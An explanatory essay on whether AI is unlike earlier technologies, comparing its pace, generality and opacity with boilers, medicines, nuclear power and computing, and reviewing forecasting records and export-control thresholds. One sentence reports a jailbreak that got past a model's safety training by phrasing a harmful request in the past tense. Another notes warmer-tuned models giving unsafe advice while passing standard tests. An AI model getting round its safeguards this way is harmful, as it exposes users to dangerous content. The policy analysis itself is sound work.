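# Is AI different from earlier technologies? Pace, generality and opacity compared

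## The claim that AI is unlike earlier technologies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with thinking, such as holding a conversation, reading a medical scan or writing a computer program. Governments have regulated dangerous technology for nearly two centuries, for example by inspecting boilers, approving medicines before sale and licensing nuclear reactors. Many scientists and officials argue that this experience will not be enough for the most capable AI. Their usual reasons are that AI improves quickly and unpredictably, that nobody can confine it to particular uses, and that the people who build it cannot fully explain how it works.

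Lawmakers who believe that AI is unlike earlier technologies will want new agencies and new kinds of rules, while those who don't can borrow from pharmaceutical or nuclear law. Borrowing is cheaper, and those laws come with a long record of what goes wrong.

### Who makes the claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made all three parts of the claim to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) traced AI's opacity to a change of method. For most of the field's history, researchers broke a problem into components, designed each one mathematically and put them together, much as engineers do with aircraft and nuclear plants. They could usually tell in advance whether a modification would help. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, replaced much of that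 design work with training on huge data sets. The resulting systems perform well, but "their internal principles of operation remain a mystery". Russell meant that the systems' insides are hard to understand, even though anyone with the files can look at them. This history also implies that opacity results from one way of building AI and is not a feature of all AI.

To illustrate AI's pace, Russell quoted the investor Ian Hogarth's figure that the computing budgets of the largest machine-learning projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012. Russell argued that no single Act of Congress could keep up with such a fast-moving field, so the United States needed an agency with the power to write rules itself. In the European Union, for example, lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, without large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in mind, and then had to add a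 new section for them. Russell was partly hopeful about AI's generality, since one future system might design bridges, run an election and teach a child to read. But he also described researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it generated forty thousand molecules predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents.

Although Russell is a leading advocate of the claim that AI is unlike earlier technologies, he did not call it impossible to regulate. He listed nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as risky things that governments regulate reasonably well. In each case, the provider must show that the product meets stated safety criteria before anyone sells or deploys it. He would keep that principle for AI, but he could not supply the criteria. Nobody knew how to write one that would stop only the systems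 that endanger humanity, and nobody had a template for safe AI comparable to a standard reactor design. Existing safety methods, in his comparison, "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list with much wider backing. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It attributes the difficulty of managing AI risk to the technology's complexity, the pace of its development and its deployment across many sectors, which are close to opacity, pace and generality. It sets out ten challenges in four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, market failures, and institutions that are slow or fail to coordinate. Together these create an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in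 ineffective rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

Only some of the obstacles AI presents support the claim that it is unlike earlier technologies. Developers keep details of their training data secret. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the harm from an accident often falls on third parties. These obstacles are serious, but nineteenth-century boiler making also involved trade secrets, hasty competitors and injured bystanders.

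The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 scientists, makes the claim more boldly, calling AI "not simply another emerging technology". The panel's reasons, which overlap only partly with Russell's, are the speed of adoption, the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, its effect on mental work, and the difficulty of making sure that its output is true. On adoption, the panel compares the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the about 15 years the World Wide Web took to reach a billion. This comparison is loose, because a billion is ten times as many people and ChatGPT's users already had the Web. How fast people adopt a product is also a different question from how fast the product improves.

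Others regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, compare it to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model starts as a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These numbers are more or less random at first, so the output is nonsense. During training, the developer's computers feed the network a stretch of text, have it predict the next word, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over a vast amount of text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model picks up facts and the rules of grammar because they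 help with prediction; no programmer writes them in. A second round of training turns the model into a usable assistant. For instance, people compare its answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the ones they prefer. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and call the total compute. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each word of training text (strictly, each word fragment). Russell put ChatGPT's 2023 model at 175 billion parameters and several hundred billion words. With 300 billion words, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Running a finished model also takes compute, and newer "reasoning" models use a lot of it because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars,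 according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Pace, generality and opacity

Pace means how fast a technology improves and how well anyone can forecast that improvement. If a technology improved quickly but on a known schedule, lawmakers could write the schedule into the rule, but quick and erratic improvement makes rules outdated in ways their drafters could not plan for. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Over a three-year legislative process, that rate would multiply the length by somewhere between 35 and 500. Even the low end is a large change for a rule to accommodate, though the figure covers one kind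 of task and the trend may not hold.

Generality means how many different uses people can make of a product without rebuilding it. Safety rules usually start from a product's purpose, such as the illness a drug treats or the pressure a vessel must hold. General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, so a regulator cannot list their uses in advance. The United Nations panel gives an example from medicine. Clinics use general-purpose AI to reduce paperwork, which it does well, while members of the public ask the same systems health questions, where a factual error can do real harm. Reportedly, one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

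Bengio and colleagues also doubt that any tests before release can anticipate every way a model might fail, because people will ask it to do so many different things. In one experiment they cite, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A flaw in one model can also affect many products, because a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. Russell's drug-discovery case is a slightly different problem, usually called dual use, which even a product that isn't general can have. In that case, researchers found a harmful use for the single skill of a specialised system.

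Opacity is the gap between being able to make something work and being able to explain or predict what it does. It differs from secrecy, because a company could publish every parameter of a model without narrowing this gap. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, partly because what a model learns is spread across so many parameters that no one part is clearly responsible for a behaviour. Regulators of mature safety-critical industries often require a figure, such as a maximum failure rate, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust one for a model's harmful behaviour.

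Regulators have to rely on testing because nobody can show from an AI system's design that it is safe, and test results can mislead. Russell described programs for the board game Go that were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as the originals on standard tests. Someone who could read the models' parameters might have foreseen these errors, which the test scores did not reveal.

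### Four earlier technologies

Steam boilers, medicines, nuclear technology and early computing are useful comparisons because each raised at least one of these problems. Most of the regulators discussed below are American.

| Technology | Dates | Main danger | Main regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | High-pressure engines from about 1800 | Explosion | US federal steamboat inspectors (laws of 1838 and 1852); states and cities on land |
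| Medicines | Factory-made drugs from the late 19th century | Poisoning, side effects, drugs that do not work | US Food and Drug Administration, with proof of safety before sale from 1938 and of effectiveness from 1962 |
| Nuclear technology | Discovery of fission in 1938, first reactor in 1942 | Release of radiation, spread of weapons | US Atomic Energy Commission from 1946, Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 1975; International Atomic Energy Agency from 1957 |
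| Early computing | Second World War to about 1990 | Faulty software, misuse of personal data, military use by rival states | No single one: export-control offices, data-protection authorities and the regulators of industries that used computers |

Computing is an awkward comparison because AI grew out of it. As Russell told the senators, AI research became possible when usable general-purpose computers appeared during the Second World War. The set also leans towards success, since societies more or less learned to live with all four technologies. That does not guarantee they will learn to live with AI.

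### What "distinct" could mean

People who call AI "qualitatively distinct" may have any of three things in mind, and they need different evidence for each.

People who say AI is unlike earlier technologies may mean that it has a property no earlier technology had. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that our lack of understanding of AI is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. A claim like that would be wrong if people had built, sold and relied on even one earlier product without being able to explain it.

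People who say AI is unlike earlier technologies may mean that it has a familiar property to a much greater degree. Finding an earlier technology with the same property does not refute this claim. Testing it requires measuring how much of the property each technology has. Differences of degree can also matter in law. The legal scholar Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls the ease of connecting people over the internet a "largely quantitative" change, since they could already deal with each other at a distance by post and telephone. American courts still struggled with it. They had to decide whether a company that runs a website has done business in every state where someone can open the page, and one federal court answered by treating "interactive" sites differently from "passive" ones.

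AI may also differ from earlier technologies by combining properties that they had one at a time. Calo makes a similar argument about robots, which combine free-flowing data with the capacity for physical harm, "arguably for the first time". With AI, the worry would be that the properties aggravate one another. Regulators have to rely on tests because AI is opaque, but the tests cover only some of its many uses, and AI changes so quickly that even good results soon describe an old model. If so, looking at the properties separately would understate the problem.

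Disputes about novelty can go on indefinitely, because any two technologies are alike in some respects and different in others. Calo asks a more practical question, whether robotics merits new laws and legal institutions. Restating the idea for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher writes that a technology warrants "moderate legal exceptionalism" if its spread would require systemic changes in law to preserve or displace an existing balance of values. That test is hard to apply to a particular rule. It is easier to use a narrower test, which asks whether a regulatory tool that worked before fails for AI because of the property in question.

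The test excludes three kinds of case. If a tool never did much good for boilers or drugs, its failure with AI does not show that AI is different. A tool that nobody has yet tried on AI has not failed. The United Nations panel notes that AI lacks the rigorous independent assessment found in the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, but this is not evidence that such assessment would not work for AI. And if a regulator fails because it has too few engineers, or because companies withhold documents, then pace, generality and opacity did not cause the failure.

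Russell found that AI has no counterpart to the approval of a standard reactor design, a tool that served nuclear regulators well. The significance of this gap depends on its cause. Nobody can work out a trained model's behaviour from its parameters, and this opacity may be what makes the tool unworkable for AI. Alternatively, the field may just be young, and its engineers may not have settled on a design worth standardising, as reactor engineers had not in 1950. In that case, the tool may still work later.

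## How well progress could be forecast, from nuclear fission to AI

Lawmakers can plan for fast progress if they know roughly what is coming. Experts on nuclear technology both underestimated and overestimated its progress. A leading physicist of the 1930s dismissed atomic power twelve years before the bomb, and officials later planned for hundreds of reactors that nobody built.

### From "moonshine" to the bomb

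In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, said in a lecture that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the lecture in a newspaper and within days thought of a way to get such power, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. If a neutron could split an atom of some element, and the split released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, and so on. Szilard did not yet know which element would sustain this chain reaction.

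He had read about atomic weapons the year before, in a novel by H. G. Wells. In 1913 Wells had even guessed the exact year in which scientists would discover artificial radioactivity, according to *Nuclear Power Development* (Bodanski, 2004). One lucky guess doesn't amount to a forecasting method, though, and even the physicists closest to the subject misread their own results. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team split uranium atoms but thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize for the supposed discovery in 1938. Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the atoms might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Otto Hahn finally discovered fission, the splitting of the nucleus, in December 1938.

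After Hahn discovered fission, the idea of a neutron chain reaction was obvious to many people at once. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it in the previous six years, but when news of fission got out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all did so independently within about a week. Germany had a secret nuclear project by the end of April. Fermi's group started the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, about six and a half years after Hahn's discovery.

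Even during those years, estimates of what a bomb would take were poor. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a French physicist, put the necessary uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that fissions easily) at 44 tons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, put it at "a pound or two". The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms, more than it strictly needed. By July 1941 the British government's MAUD committee had estimated the size of the explosion to within a factor of four, but the American plants ended up costing more than 40 times its estimate. Niels Bohr erred the other way, saying that the job would require turning the United States into "one huge factory", when the project took 0.4% of the country's output at its peak.

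Forecasts became much better once the project had funding. The United States developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in parallel, with different detonation methods, and dropped them three days apart. Ord attributes this partly to coincidence and partly to accurate timetabling, since managers could send more resources to whichever bomb was falling behind.

Ord also describes an argument between Fermi and Szilard about what caution required. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Both uses of the word are reasonable, because scientists want to avoid announcing a breakthrough that never happens, while safety officials want to avoid being unprepared for one that does. Ord noticed the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where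 AI researchers "conservatively" assumed slow progress and safety experts assumed fast progress for the same reason.

### The nuclear power stations that nobody built

After the war, the US Atomic Energy Commission made the same kind of assumption about nuclear electricity as Szilard had, and was badly wrong. Projections made in 1964 put American nuclear capacity in 1980 at 60 to 90 gigawatts (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor). The commission raised the forecast to 80 to 110 gigawatts in 1966 and to 120 to 170 in 1967. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* pointed out at the time that the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. Actual capacity in 1980 was a little over 50 gigawatts.

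The forecasts for 2000 were further off. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) report gives the commission's low figure from 1974 and the cut that a successor agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, made a year later. In 1979 the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, set out a scenario based on what the government had expected just before the Three Mile Island accident.

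| Year of forecast | Forecaster | US nuclear capacity expected in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Atomic Energy Commission | 825 to 1,500 gigawatts |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission | 850 gigawatts (low case) |
| 1975 | Energy Research and Development Administration | 625 gigawatts (low case) |
| 1979 | GAO, on expectations before Three Mile Island | 340 gigawatts |
| | Actual capacity | just under 100 gigawatts |

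The GAO also considered a scenario in which the government issued no more construction permits and utilities only finished the plants that already had them. That would have given 152 gigawatts by the early 1990s. Even this was one and a half times what the country ended up with, because utilities abandoned plants that had permits as well as those still being planned. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, they ordered 259 reactors in all and cancelled 124.

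Forecasters had assumed that a boom in reactor orders would continue. Manufacturers sold early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs, which made nuclear power look cheaper than it was, and utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. Forecasts of energy demand were also wrong. An article from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences compares several models from the early 1970s, all of which greatly overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000. The modellers had extrapolated from years of cheap oil and did not foresee the price shocks of the 1970s or the efficiency measures that followed.

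Officials had the physics of reactors right but misjudged what reactors would cost and how much electricity people would want. Forecasts of what a technology can do and of how much people will use it can therefore be wrong independently of each other.

### How far off a typical forecast is

Fission and nuclear power are famous partly because the forecasts were so bad, so they say little about the usual case. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the usual case. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. These ranged from transistors and solar panels to beer and a great many industrial chemicals. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they dropped, because its cost had risen. (American forecasts of that cost were about a factor of three too low for several decades.)

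Their model is simple. Technologies tend to get cheaper by a percentage each year, so Farmer and Lafond worked with y, the logarithm of cost:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is a random shock whose typical size is K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks have lasting effects. If costs fall less than usual one year, the next year starts from that higher level, and costs don't tend to return to the old trend line.

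To make a forecast, one averages the yearly changes over the past m years and assumes that the average will continue for τ more years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up at a rate of K² a year, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m observations, and an error in the drift grows with every year of the forecast. That contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

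variance of forecast error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond multiply this variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K is also an estimate. The correction increases the variance by about 12% with 20 years of data and doubles it with five.

Suppose K is 0.2 and a forecaster uses 20 years of data to predict costs ten years ahead. If we ignore the correction, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 5), or 0.6, so the standard deviation is 0.77. This is measured in the logarithm of cost, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2. If the cost has been falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, and the actual cost should fall between 17% and 80% of today's about two times in three.

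In practice the range is wider. A good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind, so shocks cancel out less than the simple formula assumes. With the persistence that best fitted Farmer and Lafond's data, the factor in the example rises from 2.2 to 2.8. The upper end of the range becomes 104% of today's cost, so a decade with no progress would be only mildly surprising.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, using only the previous few years of data each time. The forecasts reached up to 20 years ahead, and once Farmer and Lafond had allowed for persistence, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. Their method also gives a regulator a known margin of error, which expert opinion usually lacks. For example, they estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would have a higher price in 2030 than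 in 2013.

Knowing more about the industry may not improve forecasts much. A rival rule, Wright's law, ties falling costs to the total number of units ever made rather than to the passage of time. The 2017 follow-up *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared the two rules and found that their forecasts mostly err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The most useful finding for AI is that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. On average, K, the size of the yearly shocks, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Milk got cheaper by 2% a year with little noise, while DNA sequencing improved very quickly, with shocks nearly as large as the trend. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify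 fluctuations.

This relationship makes it harder to forecast what level a fast-improving technology will reach by a given date, but no harder to forecast when it will reach a given level. If a technology's cost falls by about 40% a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.5), K should be around 0.4. With 20 years of data, a forecast only three years ahead is then uncertain by a factor of 2.1, nearly as much as the ten-year forecast in the earlier example. But an error of that size amounts to about a year and a half of the technology's usual progress. For a technology improving by 10% a year, the typical error at three years is closer to two years of progress.

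### Sudden breaks

A random walk with shocks of ordinary size does not account for a jump like the atomic bomb. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends, measuring each by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. Ten events clearly equalled more than a hundred years. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missiles and a superconductor that worked at unexpectedly high temperatures. Another five equalled between ten and a hundred years.

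Nuclear weapons are on the list of ten. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace mentions several possible reasons for the jump, including a newly discovered source of energy, a huge investment, and a chain reaction that doesn't start below a critical mass. But Ord notes that explosive power per dollar did not jump, since an early plutonium bomb probably cost more to build than the equivalent amount of TNT.

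The count of ten events in 37 trends comes mostly from cases that looked likely to contain a jump, because AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research project behind Grace's article, focused on them. Its published share of trends with a large, clear jump, 32%, is therefore probably too high for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count, with looser definitions, that found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Both figures also cover a technology's whole history, sometimes thousands of years, so a one-in-four chance of a great leap at some point in that history means a small chance in any one legislative term.

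Some of these jumps were foreseeable. Aircraft got steadily faster after 1903, but they could not set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, although aircraft had not suddenly improved. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles brought in the same way.

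### Why AI's abilities are hard to date

Parts of AI progress are very regular. During training, developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases, along a curve called a scaling law. OpenAI researchers published a version in 2020 in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. That prediction was more accurate than the estimates for an atomic bomb that Britain's MAUD committee made in 1941.

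*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a "forecastability test", under which AI counts as an ordinary technology as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. Makrehchi judges that so far they do. Whether AI passes depends on what performance means. Scaling laws predict loss well. Regulators instead want to know when a model will be able to break into a bank's computers or help someone make a pathogen, and scaling laws don't predict when either will happen.

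One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. An 11% improvement could come from better grammar, better chemistry or a better memory for football results, and the average doesn't show how much each contributed. Another is that useful tasks often require many correct steps in a row. If a job has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. The improvement at each step is modest and gradual, but, as with the transatlantic flight, anyone who tests only the whole job will see a useless system turn into a useful one. Someone who measured the single steps could, in principle, predict the change.

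New ways of improving a model are harder to anticipate. Developers now also reward models for successful attempts at problems, let them work for longer before answering, and connect them to software tools. A scaling law for the first stage of training does not cover these methods.

### How forecasts of AI have done

The best recent assessment is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

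Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, includes his own misses. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that, unsure whether the faster trend would last, he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% on such a test is a doubling, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

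A different group forecast results on the same test much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people whose median forecast for FrontierMath, made about a year ahead, was almost exactly right. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was therefore lower than the survey's median for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
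|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
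| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey is the strongest evidence that AI progress can be forecast, but its sample is an obvious weakness. The AI Digest, which ran it, recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. People who always expect rapid progress will seem accurate in a year of rapid progress. But Epoch AI found that respondents who expected this milestone later forecast about as well, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the result. The survey also covered only one year, which is easier to forecast than a longer period.

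The survey's respondents did worse on a question about weapons risk, which matters more to regulators. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but they underrated how much a model could help a person with only basic training. An outcome given a 30% chance is not very surprising, but the error concerned a particular ability rather than general progress.

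The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

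AI agents have improved at a similar speed on paid work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design and data work, at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which is about four doublings in 13 months. Two other leading models scored about 21% in the same results, so a regulator that tested only one of those could have underestimated the state of the art by about half.

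### Ability and adoption

Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than it is improving. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

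Forecasters have been closer on AI's use at work and its effects on the economy. Most members of a panel that included Todd expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Revenue, however, has exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Overall, though, AI has progressed at only 70 to 90% of the speed in that scenario.

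Forecasters expected too much of nuclear power after a rush of orders, but too little of AI revenue after two or three years of rapid growth. One plausible reason is that a reactor takes many years to build, which gives a utility time to cancel its order, while an office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. An office can stop just as quickly, so this speed might not always favour AI.

Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with some harms but not others. Before AI can displace workers across an industry, most firms there have to adopt it, so regulators will get some warning from the statistics. But a criminal can use AI to help with a cyberattack while three-quarters of businesses have yet to adopt it.

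### Less predictable, or only faster?

AI is progressing fast, but the evidence that it is less predictable than earlier technologies is weaker than it looks, because a fast technology produces large misses even when its progress is no more erratic than usual. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was out by a factor of three. Measured in time, it was out by more than three years: he expected a score of about 97% in 2030, and models came close that much earlier. For a forecast about five years ahead, Farmer and Lafond's results imply a typical error of two to two and a half years of progress. Those results are for costs rather than test scores, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that his forecast was worse than average without being extraordinary. By contrast, the 1972 forecast of nuclear capacity was too high by a factor of between 8 and 15.

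If the solution from September 2026 holds up, the surveyed researchers' mathematics forecast was wrong by almost three decades, and the error appeared less than two years after they made it. An error that large is far outside the normal range for a technology with a track record. It resembles the failure over fission, where physicists also had no earlier successes to extrapolate from. AI seems about as predictable as other technologies when forecasters can extend a trend, but predicting when a model will first do something important seems about as hard as predicting fission was. Early computing was probably similar. Transistor prices fell by about 40% a year for decades, and the fall was steadier than its speed would suggest, but nobody could have worked out from those prices when someone would invent the spreadsheet.

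AI may differ from fission in how often the second kind of question comes up. Fission was one discovery, and within weeks physicists in several countries understood what it might mean. AI models keep gaining abilities, in fields as far apart as mathematics and biology, and a separate rule may depend on each ability. The forecasting record is also short. Over eighteen months, most forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. That could reflect one acceleration that everybody missed, in which case forecasters may already have adjusted (Todd says his own forecasts were more accurate after 2025). Or the acceleration may continue, particularly as AI does more of the research itself.

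For now, the speed of progress alone is enough to cause trouble for any rule that contains a number, such as the computer speed limits in export law. For the technology with a logarithmic rate of 0.5, Farmer and Lafond's simple formula gives an uncertainty of a factor of 2.1 after three years, but only 1.5 after one. A regulator that can revise its numbers every year would therefore have much less to forecast than a legislature that revises them every three.

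## Technical thresholds in law and how fast they age

Forecasts improve as a technology matures, so legislators may want to wait before they regulate it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained the drawback of waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change because few factories, jobs or habits depend on it, but nobody knows which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct later.

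A related difficulty is that technology changes faster than law, which lawyers call the "pacing problem". In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) puts part of the blame on "ossification", meaning that American agencies face so many procedures and legal risks when changing a rule that they often leave the old one in place. Dickinson concludes that legislators should rarely write rules for particular technologies and should let courts apply general law on fraud, injury and contract. General law contains few technical numbers, so it ages slowly. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm. That may be tolerable when a chatbot defames somebody, but it helps little when a hostile government might use an imported supercomputer to design weapons. For such dangers, governments often use technical thresholds, which are numbers above which legal duties apply.

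### The speed limit on exported computers

The United States has long required licences to export its fastest computers, because they can help a buyer design nuclear weapons or break codes. From 1991 officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's design rather than measured by running it. In 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. The table shows the speed above which a sale to the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, needed a licence. The two earliest limits predate the tiers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), written for Congress, supplies most of the figures, and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) supplies those for February 2000.

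| Date of change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Increase in civilian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
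| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling every 15 months on average, while the military limit doubled every 11 months. There were no increases in the first three and a half years, then five in the next two and a half.

Congress had made quick revision harder with a law passed in 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above a certain speed to a third-tier country, and the president could raise that speed only by justifying the change to Congress and then waiting about six months. When the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised the military licensing limit to 6,500 MTOPS, the new limit took effect at once, but the matching increase in the notification level had to wait. The next notification level, 12,500 MTOPS, came into force on 14 August 2000. Sixteen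 days later, the Clinton administration announced that the level would rise to 28,000. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days that October.

Officials chose each number largely by asking what computer makers were about to sell. They expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common in early 2001, so they set the August 2000 limit just above that rating. The 190,000 limit matched the rating of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By those ratings, the speed of each processor had less than doubled while the number of processors had quadrupled, so a forecast based on chip speeds alone would have missed most of the increase.

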